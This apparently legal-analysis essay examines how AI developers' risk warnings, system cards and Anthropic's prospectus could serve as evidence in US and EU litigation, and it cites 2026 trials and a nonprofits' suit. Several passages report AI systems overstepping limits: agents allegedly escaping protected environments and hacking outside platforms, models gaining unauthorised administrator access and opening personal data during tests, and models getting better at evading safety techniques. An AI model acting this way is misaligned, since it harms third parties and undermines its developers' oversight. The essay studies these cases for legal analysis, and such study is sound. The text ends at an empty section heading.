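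Alder's terms of use, statement (d), would fail this test. They prohibit certain conduct by users, as YOLO's notices did, but do not commit Alder to doing anything. Suppose Alder opened a public gallery for its users' pictures and announced, "If you report a nude image of yourself, we will remove it within 24 hours." A woman whose report went unanswered for a month could sue over that promise, even if the man who posted the picture had made it with another company's tool. She would have little need to rely on the promise if Alder's own assistant had made the picture, because Alder would then have helped to create it.

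OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" looks more like Grindr's general statement about safety than the specific promise Yahoo made by phone. But the *Grindr* rule mainly limits claims about other people's content. If a chatbot's answers are its developer's own, a state can challenge OpenAI's statement under the ordinary test for deception, which doesn't require a promise.

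### The social media trials of 2026

Plaintiffs suing social media companies have mostly tried to get around Section 230 by attacking the design of the apps. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable in such a case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers compared features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications to a "digital casino".

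They also showed the jury documents that Meta's managers had written to one another. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Meta's rules required users to be at least 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. The documents are damaging because they make the age limit look insincere, but they do not show what Instagram did to Kaley. The companies pointed out that she had suffered abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

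The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube for $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported that jurors found "malice, oppression, or fraud", which California requires for punitive damages. Meta later asked the judge to set the verdict aside under Section 230, arguing that Kaley was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since endless scrolling would not be addictive without content. But the Ninth Circuit has rejected the claim that Section 230 applies whenever the harm would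 not have happened without other people's posts.

New Mexico's case against Meta relied more directly on Meta's public assurances. The state alleged that the company had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

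Quartz reports that jurors reached the $375 million total by finding 37,500 violations of each of two provisions and applying the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. A juror said 37,500 was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers in the state Meta might have affected. State officials had wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users, a figure they said Meta had supplied. In cases like this, a company's own user statistics can set the scale of the penalty.

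In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the winning side, puts the total at $942 million, including $567 million for young people's mental health. The judge also ordered five years of supervised changes, such as time limits for minors and prominent warnings about risks. He declined to impose strict age verification, leaving that to the legislature.

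The largest sum came from a settlement. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end a trial in Oakland, California, and settle the claims of 47 states, 29 of which had sued, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion and includes the District of Columbia and some territories. Levy's later figure, quoted earlier, was $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. A settlement doesn't resolve questions of law or fact, but it indicates what a company will pay to avoid a jury's decision.

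The Ninth Circuit held on 10 August that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground must therefore usually go through discovery and wait until the case ends to appeal, which may bring more internal documents to light. Mike Masnick, a critic of the ruling, argues in *Section 230* (Masnick and Beadon, 2026) that the law's main benefit was ending bad cases as early as possible.

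AI developers can expect the same kind of evidence to be used against them. Memos about attracting users younger than the stated minimum age would be just as damaging to a chatbot company. Plaintiffs also wouldn't have to separate the product's design from what other users posted, because a private chat has no other users. Causation could be easier to argue too, since a transcript records what the chatbot told the person who was harmed, while Kaley's lawyers had to link her illness to years of scrolling. But the evidence against Meta covered many years and a mature business, and a young developer may have fewer documents that show managers choosing growth over a danger they understood.

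### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

Unlike Section 230, the European Union's Digital Services Act makes a host's protection depend partly on what the host knows. But the Act does not require hosts to monitor everything, and they do not lose protection merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content.

Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, public health and people's mental well-being. The companies must take reasonable measures against the risks they find, pay for an independent audit, and publish reports on the results, though they may leave out confidential information. The European Commission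 can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

An American platform can choose to say nothing about the harm its service does to teenagers. In Europe a platform as large as Instagram has to address the subject in public every year, so acknowledging such a risk is weak evidence of its attitude. A court or regulator learns more from how serious the company thought the risk was, which remedies it considered, and whether its internal research agrees with what it published. A platform can also breach the law by saying too little. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive features could harm users' well-being.

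The Act already affects AI products that are part of large platforms. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised pictures of real women, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to its service. Launching a feature without an assessment would be a breach even if nobody at X had foreseen the pictures. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold, although lawmakers had in mind search engines that list other people's pages.

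An American plaintiff can also offer a company's European risk assessment as evidence of notice. The company can reply that it wrote the report because the law required it, which is a fair point about its motives but doesn't change what it knew. Section 230 would still be an obstacle to a claim against a platform that only hosts other people's posts. A developer whose chatbot wrote the harmful words probably wouldn't have that defence.

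## Warnings of catastrophe and disclosures to investors

European law requires very large platforms to publish their risks every year. American law requires similar disclosures mainly from companies that sell shares to the public, but AI executives have also voluntarily given warnings far more serious than those in most prospectuses. These warnings are the most general statements developers make, and four nonprofits based a lawsuit on them in November 2026.

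### The nonprofits' suit

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI entities in San Francisco on 12 November. They want the court to prevent a catastrophe and aren't seeking money for anyone a chatbot has hurt.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. It also alleges an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

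The Unfair Competition Law, which Adam Raine's parents also use, lets private plaintiffs ask a judge to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, though not to award damages. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement
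- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into outsiders' computers
- deploying models that may slip out of their makers' control

Breaking into computers is already a crime, although a court would have to decide whether a developer commits it when its model breaks in without instructions. But no statute in force forbids building superintelligence, so to stop that the nonprofits need their argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A California appeal court accepted such a claim over marketing in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), upholding liability over lead paint because companies had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The local governments in that case could show that the lead was already in houses, whereas the nonprofits have evidence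 of some break-ins and a false police report, and must persuade a judge that a far larger harm is close and likely enough to justify an order now.

The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). California judges may decline a claim under this statute if the remedy would make them do a regulator's work, and supervising the research of five developers would come close to that. The companies could also cite the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, which calls for outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or penalty.

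OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a pause is impossible. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that, after Florida asked for its own order in September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

The nonprofits must also show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, this statute has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so Irreplaceable's claim may be enough.

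Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

The statements that the nonprofits quote vary in value as evidence. Altman followed his 2015 remark about the end of the world by saying, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created." He is a defendant in Florida but not here, and the remark predates OpenAI. Elon Musk was already running SpaceX in 2014 when he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", but he wasn't speaking for the company. Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgement of "many important concerns" is too mild to help much. A Google DeepMind paper is easier to use because the laboratory published it. Its researchers wrote that AI matching human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently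 destroy humanity".

In a negligence suit, a warning can show notice even if it was inaccurate. A nuisance claim depends on whether the danger is real, so the nonprofits need these warnings to be true. They write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and add that science and independent experts support the executives. Their case will probably depend on those experts, because a chief executive's stated odds are only an estimate.

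### Anthropic's prospectus

Some of the nonprofits' newest evidence came from Anthropic. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

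Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company are concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if such systems are not developed and operated with appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

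*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 filing that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also says that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as possible misuses, and says that bad actors have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks.

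Anthropic also reports that four of its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. The company says it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

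Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. The company has more ordinary exposure too. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without limit, and that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Its customers may also have little insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that by April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Even if a court held a developer liable for a catastrophe, victims might therefore collect only a fraction of their losses.

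Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. Anthropic included the warning about insurance in an amended filing on 10 November, and the nonprofits quoted it two days later.

### Why a company can't leave the risk out

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the law required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, so leaving out a serious known risk can create liability.

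The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. In June, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. A 10% chance of losing all of that would be an expected loss of about $97 billion, and a 1% chance would be nearly $10 billion. An executive who gives such odds in interviews could hardly leave the risk out of the prospectus.

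A company has more freedom to stay silent outside documents that must include certain information. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's main anti-fraud rule does not punish pure silence. The rule does punish half-truths, and a risk factor can be a half-truth if the company warns that something "could" happen when it already has.

In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose this and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let investors' claims proceed in 2021, and in 2023 it allowed similar claims against Facebook, which had warned that people could misuse its data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court took up the Facebook case but dismissed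 it in November 2024 without deciding it. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, takes a narrower view because it holds that readers understand risk factors to concern the future and don't expect them to report past events. The SEC disagrees, and in 2024 it fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical after hackers had broken in twice.

A careful company therefore says that past incidents have happened, as Anthropic did when it wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented. It can also amend the filing as events occur. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, five days after the nonprofits sued. But the wording that protects a company from its shareholders gives injured people better evidence, because it is a report of something that went wrong rather than a general worry.

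### Forecasts, opinions and notice

A forecast that AI may destroy civilisation concerns technology that mostly doesn't exist yet. It shows that the speaker had thought about the danger, but it proves almost nothing about a chatbot now on sale. The same is true of the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction.

An executive's numerical forecast is an opinion about probability. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, according to the nonprofits, while Nolan reports that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. The figures are for different events, since a disaster could be very bad without killing everyone. Both cover the future of AI as a whole, including what rivals and governments do, so neither is an estimate of how dangerous Claude is.

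In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how they reached it. For example, investors would have a claim if a prospectus said "we believe our safeguards are adequate" when the company's own testers had reported the opposite. In a suit by an injured person, a sincere opinion is mainly evidence of what the speaker believed.

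Defendants could argue that their stated belief in the danger was partly for show. Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. This defence would be awkward because the company would have to tell a jury that its chief executive had exaggerated a danger that it had also described to investors, who could then sue.

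The S-1's passages about incidents are stronger evidence of foreseeability. Suppose that in 2027 a Claude model finds a password, breaks into a hospital's network and copies patients' records. The hospital could cite the S-1 to show that Anthropic knew its models had done almost exactly this. The hospital would still have to show what Anthropic should have changed, and Anthropic could describe what it had fixed since the tests.

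The length of the filing is a poor guide to how useful it will be to a particular victim. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among people who depend on it. He argues that a prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders and leaves out the harm it could do to everyone else. A patient harmed after a doctor stopped checking the AI's work would find almost nothing in the filing to cite.

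### Abnormally dangerous activities

Warnings of catastrophe fit strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities better than they fit other legal theories. Under this rule, a demolition firm that blasts rock must pay for the neighbours' broken walls however careful it was. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A risk can be highly significant because the harm would be enormous, even if it is unlikely. Many states, including California, use an older list of factors that also weighs the activity's value to the community.

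Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for applying this doctrine to frontier AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence suit, the victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its developer intends, there may be no such precaution, and a developer that followed the industry's best practice would pay nothing. Under strict liability it would still have to pay, which would give it a reason to invest in better methods or to wait.

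Weil also proposes a way to deter harms too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose one kind of failure causes, on average, 1,000 accidents costing $1 million each for every catastrophe costing $1 trillion. No developer could pay for the catastrophe, so the threat of liability for it deters developers much less than it should. Weil would have courts collect the money earlier, as punitive damages in the smaller cases. In this example, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion per accident, which is the catastrophe's cost divided by 1,000.

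That award would be 1,000 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Weil would also drop the normal requirement of some proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Legislators could probably solve part of the problem by charging a fee or requiring insurance, though requiring insurance would work only if insurers offered the coverage.

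The strongest reply based on the doctrine itself, at least for misuse, is that it covers only dangers that remain "even when everyone involved takes reasonable care". Someone who uses a chatbot to make a poison is not taking reasonable care, and the harm would not occur if they were. In 1984 an appeal court rejected a similar claim against a handgun maker, reasoning that the danger lay in using guns and not in selling them. The doctrine fits much better where a model causes the harm by itself, as when an agent shuts down a power station while trying to finish a task.

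Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, explained another limit in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Negligence law could deal with the problem because somebody had been careless with the car. Developers can make the same argument about most AI accidents. They may also argue that starting an activity is negligent if it is too risky even when carried out carefully. Weil answers that courts in negligence cases seldom ask whether a company should have undertaken the activity at all.

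Whether AI is in common usage is a closer question. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. The Restatement's comments treat electricity lines as common even though a single company runs them, because they reach nearly every home. That comparison should protect the developer of a released chatbot, but it would hardly cover an unreleased system that does its own research inside a laboratory.

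Developers' statements are useful evidence on whether the danger would remain despite reasonable care, though less so than they first appear. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk applies only if appropriate safeguards are absent, so its lawyers could argue that it describes a danger care can prevent. Its admission that safeguards are incomplete and that people have got past them helps a plaintiff more. The nonprofits' claim that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems is even closer to the legal test, but it is the plaintiffs' own allegation. Even a plaintiff who proved all this could recover only for physical harm that had already occurred, so the doctrine alone would not produce the freeze the nonprofits want.

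### Warnings as political advocacy

Many of these statements come from people who are trying to change the law. Amodei warned a Senate hearing in July 2023 that AI could help people carry out biological attacks, and the nonprofits cite a news report about the hearing. The companies will probably object that they are being sued for political speech.

The First Amendment does not generally prevent plaintiffs from using developers' public warnings as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a longer sentence for a young man who had urged his friends to attack a boy because the boy was white. The Court held that the Constitution does not bar the use of speech as evidence to prove the elements of a crime, or motive or intent. Courts have applied the same reasoning to civil claims. A plaintiff may therefore offer Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's testimony to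 Congress to show what he knew, but may not ask a court to punish him for having testified.

There are limits on using speech as evidence. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because prosecutors had told the jury that the defendant belonged to a racist prison gang, which had nothing to do with the murder. By the same reasoning, a judge should exclude an executive's support for regulation if it only serves to make the company look hypocritical. Government retaliation is a different problem because the speech is the reason for the penalty. According to Nolan, a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over military use of its models, but in September an appeal panel upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

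Companies can also invoke the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two antitrust cases of the 1960s. In the first, railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning the government, whatever their motives. Lower courts have since extended this protection to other kinds of lawsuit. But the *Pennington* ruling allows a judge to admit evidence of petitioning if it helps to show the purpose and character of other conduct and isn't unduly prejudicial. The doctrine would stop the nonprofits from treating a lobbying campaign as the unlawful practice, but the practices they list are acts of development and deployment. It therefore gives the companies at most an argument about whether their lobbying can be used as evidence.

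The doctrine might matter more in a suit that accuses developers of slowing AI down. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to do so (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). The doctrine would protect a joint appeal to Congress for a slower pace, but not a private agreement among competitors to release weaker products.

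### Alder's weapons warning

In statement (e), Alder warned investors that people could misuse its technology to make weapons. Suppose its staff had learned three months before the share sale that a user had bypassed the safeguards and obtained workable instructions for a nerve agent. The word "could" would then mislead investors, at least in courts that follow the Alphabet ruling. If the share price fell when the press reported the incident, people who had bought the shares could sue without proving that anyone at Alder meant to deceive them.

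Alder could avoid that suit by describing the incident in the prospectus. If another user later got past the safeguards in the same way and poisoned people, the victims' families would quote that description to prove notice. The original warning would help them much less. It shows that Alder had thought of weapons, which makes it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable, but the families would still need to propose a safer design that would have stopped the poisoner.

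The families could easily get either version before a jury, even in California, because Alder authorised the prospectus. Alder could not call the prospectus political advocacy, since securities law required it. But the families would probably fail if they argued that Alder's business was abnormally dangerous, because the poisoner was not taking reasonable care and Alder sells an ordinary assistant.

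Statement (e) doesn't help the 15-year-old who asked about her medication, because it concerns a different danger. She couldn't rely on strict liability for dangerous activities anyway, because the Restatement excludes people who come into contact with the activity to get some benefit from it, and she was using the assistant for advice.

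## Whether candour is punished

Securities law leaves Alder little choice about describing the nerve-agent incident in its prospectus. But developers publish much of what they say about risk voluntarily, and one argument against using it in court is that they will stop:

1. Lawyers use a company's warnings and test results as evidence against it.
2. This raises the company's expected liability, meaning what lawsuits will cost it on average.
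3. Companies respond by testing less, writing less down or publishing less.
4. Their products become less safe.

Lawyers certainly do use such documents, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

### The paper trail

Florida quoted OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the nonprofits quoted Anthropic's prospectus. Lawyers suing AI companies have "a historic paper trail to tap", as VandeHei and Allen wrote in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

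But some of the most damaging documents at trial have been internal ones, such as the memo about "tweens" that jurors saw in the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube. Meta could not have kept that memo from the jury by publishing less, because discovery covers most of what a company has written down. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have to write less down or avoid finding things out, and either would harm safety more than a less detailed system card would.

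### Viscusi's mock jurors

The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish a company for having weighed a risk before accepting it. He gave each of 489 people eligible for jury service one version of a story about deaths linked to a car's electrical system. A better design would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a car. In every version, the courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and the carmaker had since changed the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award them and how much.

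The versions differed in what the maker had done beforehand. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi reported a sequel with 206 new participants and two more versions. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarises the results:

| What the maker had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of cost against risk | 85% | $1 million |
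| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the level of court awards | No lower | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the maker never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how earlier ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's own method faced the largest awards. Viscusi suspects that participants treated its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to teach the company anything.

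These results support the claim that analysis raises liability, but they also suggest that avoiding analysis gives a company little protection. The maker that did no analysis believed the risk was insignificant, and its car had one of the best safety records in its class, yet 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. Analysis mostly changed the size of the award. The sequel had only about a hundred people per version, so the gap between 85% and 89% could easily be due to chance, and even the drop to 76% is not conclusive. The abstract of Viscusi's working paper reports that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, while his 2015 account reports a change only in their size.

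Participants answered a questionnaire alone, without hearing from lawyers on either side. Deliberation might not have helped the company, though. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews a book of some twenty such experiments, co-written by Viscusi, and reports that awards became larger and more variable when people decided as a group. Judges may be a better safeguard, since Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges were less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk and less inclined to demand zero risk.

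Real verdicts fit this pattern. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after six people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo by a GM engineer, who valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, while moving the tank would have cost $8.59. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In 1997 a jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old thrown from a minivan, but an appeal court overturned the award.

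It is hard to tell from such verdicts what the jurors were punishing. A better latch for the minivan would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling, and a jury comparing 50 cents with a dead child might be angry even if the company had done no analysis. The plaintiffs also alleged that Chrysler had decided it would be cheaper to conceal the defect than to fix it, which is a much more serious accusation than studying it. Viscusi's experiment is more informative because it kept the accident and the cost of the fix the same.

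Punitive awards are also rare. In a reply to Viscusi reported by Multinational Monitor (1999), the legal scholar David Luban said that juries award them in only about 3% of the cases plaintiffs win, with a median of about $50,000. Critics like Viscusi look at the average, which a few very large awards raise. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, those awards matter more than the median.

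It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI developers. The mock-juror studies that involve AI have mostly asked about doctors who follow or ignore a machine's advice. A system card also differs from the documents in Viscusi's experiments because a failure rate doesn't put a price on anyone's life. Jurors may therefore find Alder's 2% less offensive than Ford's $200,000, though a lawyer could change that by multiplying the 2% by the number of users.

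### The Pinto memorandum

Ford's $200,000 comes from the best-known document in this debate, a memorandum Ford wrote because it expected a federal safety rule. The memorandum compared the cost of preventing fires after rollovers with the benefits. At $11 per vehicle, the change would have cost $137.5 million, which implies 12.5 million vehicles, far more than Ford's Pintos alone. Ford put the benefits at $49.6 million, using the $200,000 figure for each burn death. People usually remember the memorandum as a calculation that it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix the car.

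*Grimshaw v. Ford* involved a rear-end collision, but the memorandum concerned a different kind of accident. According to Viscusi, the plaintiffs nevertheless used it to portray Ford as callous. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial court reduced to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced sum, and the managers' response to Ford's crash tests gave it better grounds for doing so than the memorandum did.

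*Grimshaw* is therefore weak evidence that courts punish companies for analysing risk. It is better evidence that people can misread such an analysis for decades, which may worry a company's lawyers just as much.

Another Ford document better deserved its reputation. In *Ford v. Stubblefield* (1984), a Georgia case about a death in a burning Mustang II, the jury saw an internal recommendation to put off safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million, and awarded $8 million in punitive damages. The document recorded a decision to delay protection for profit, so the jurors were punishing the decision itself.

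### General Motors' forbidden words

In 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. GM had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't tell the federal safety agency about the defect until seven years later, although the law requires carmakers to report defects within five days. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch. By January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

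The agency attached an internal GM memo to its settlement with the company. The memo warned staff against using "judgment words" in reports and presentations, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and even "safety", as well as "deathtrap", "powder keg" and "you're toast". Another memo gave employees who drove company cars examples of unhelpful comments, such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen".

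Some of this advice was sensible. The memo asked for engineering results and facts, and an engineer who reports how often a switch fails is more useful than one who writes "powder keg". But it is hard to tell a manager that a problem is urgent without words like "safety" and "defect". GM officials classed the switch as a matter of "convenience", and Viscusi suggests they may have done so because safety concerns were suppressed. If so, this is a rare case in which guarded language can be linked to a dangerous product staying on the road.

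Viscusi goes further and argues that carmakers stopped doing systematic analyses because juries had punished them for doing so. The 315-page report that GM commissioned on the switch mentions no safety study of it. But Viscusi concedes that nobody knows whether fear of litigation created GM's culture. A company may also discourage talk of defects because recalls are expensive, or because managers dislike bad news. The list of words didn't protect GM, since it became an exhibit in the government's case.

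### AI developers' behaviour

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. Two months later, the company published figures on users in crisis and its models' failure rates. The lawsuit evidently did not stop OpenAI from publishing numbers about suicide, although developers should have published less as suits multiplied if lawsuits discouraged candour. But the company had an improvement to announce, which makes disclosure easier, and it was under pressure from regulators and the press as well as the courts.

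Other developers' publishing records are mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Haste is a more likely explanation for the delay and the omission than fear of juries, because both companies were releasing models every few months and few lawsuits over chatbots had been filed. Anthropic's cards grew from about 40 pages for Claude 3 in 2024 to about 120 for Claude 4 in 2025, though the added length doesn't necessarily mean more candour.

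Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Fear of liability could explain this, since nobody can sue a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn. But protocols also cost money and slow releases, which would be reason enough to drop them.

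The clearest evidence that lawyers interfere with safety research comes from Meta's social media business. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or soften findings about harm to teenagers, in order to limit its liability. Legal advice is normally confidential, but the judge held that these communications were not protected. An AI developer has the same reason to advise its researchers this way.

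Anthropic's prospectus describes a political risk of candour that has little to do with harm to users. The company told investors that its public positions and its executives' statements had attracted criticism from "influential political figures". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic says it could also face enforcement that similar rivals might not, and worse treatment over government contracts and its employees' visas. The dispute with the Pentagon makes the risk more than theoretical. But Anthropic says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

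Nolan notes that Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Securities law punishes omissions, so the prospectus is weak evidence of how candid the company would be if it had a choice.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is better evidence, because Anthropic agreed to it without being sued. Neely (2026) explains in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that six METR staff have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, though it decides what falls into them, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A company mainly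 concerned with keeping evidence from plaintiffs would be unlikely to invite outsiders to write and publish more of it. Neely, a former lawyer, thinks that someone will eventually test a company's safety claims anyway, and that an evaluation costs less than a lawsuit.

### The price of silence

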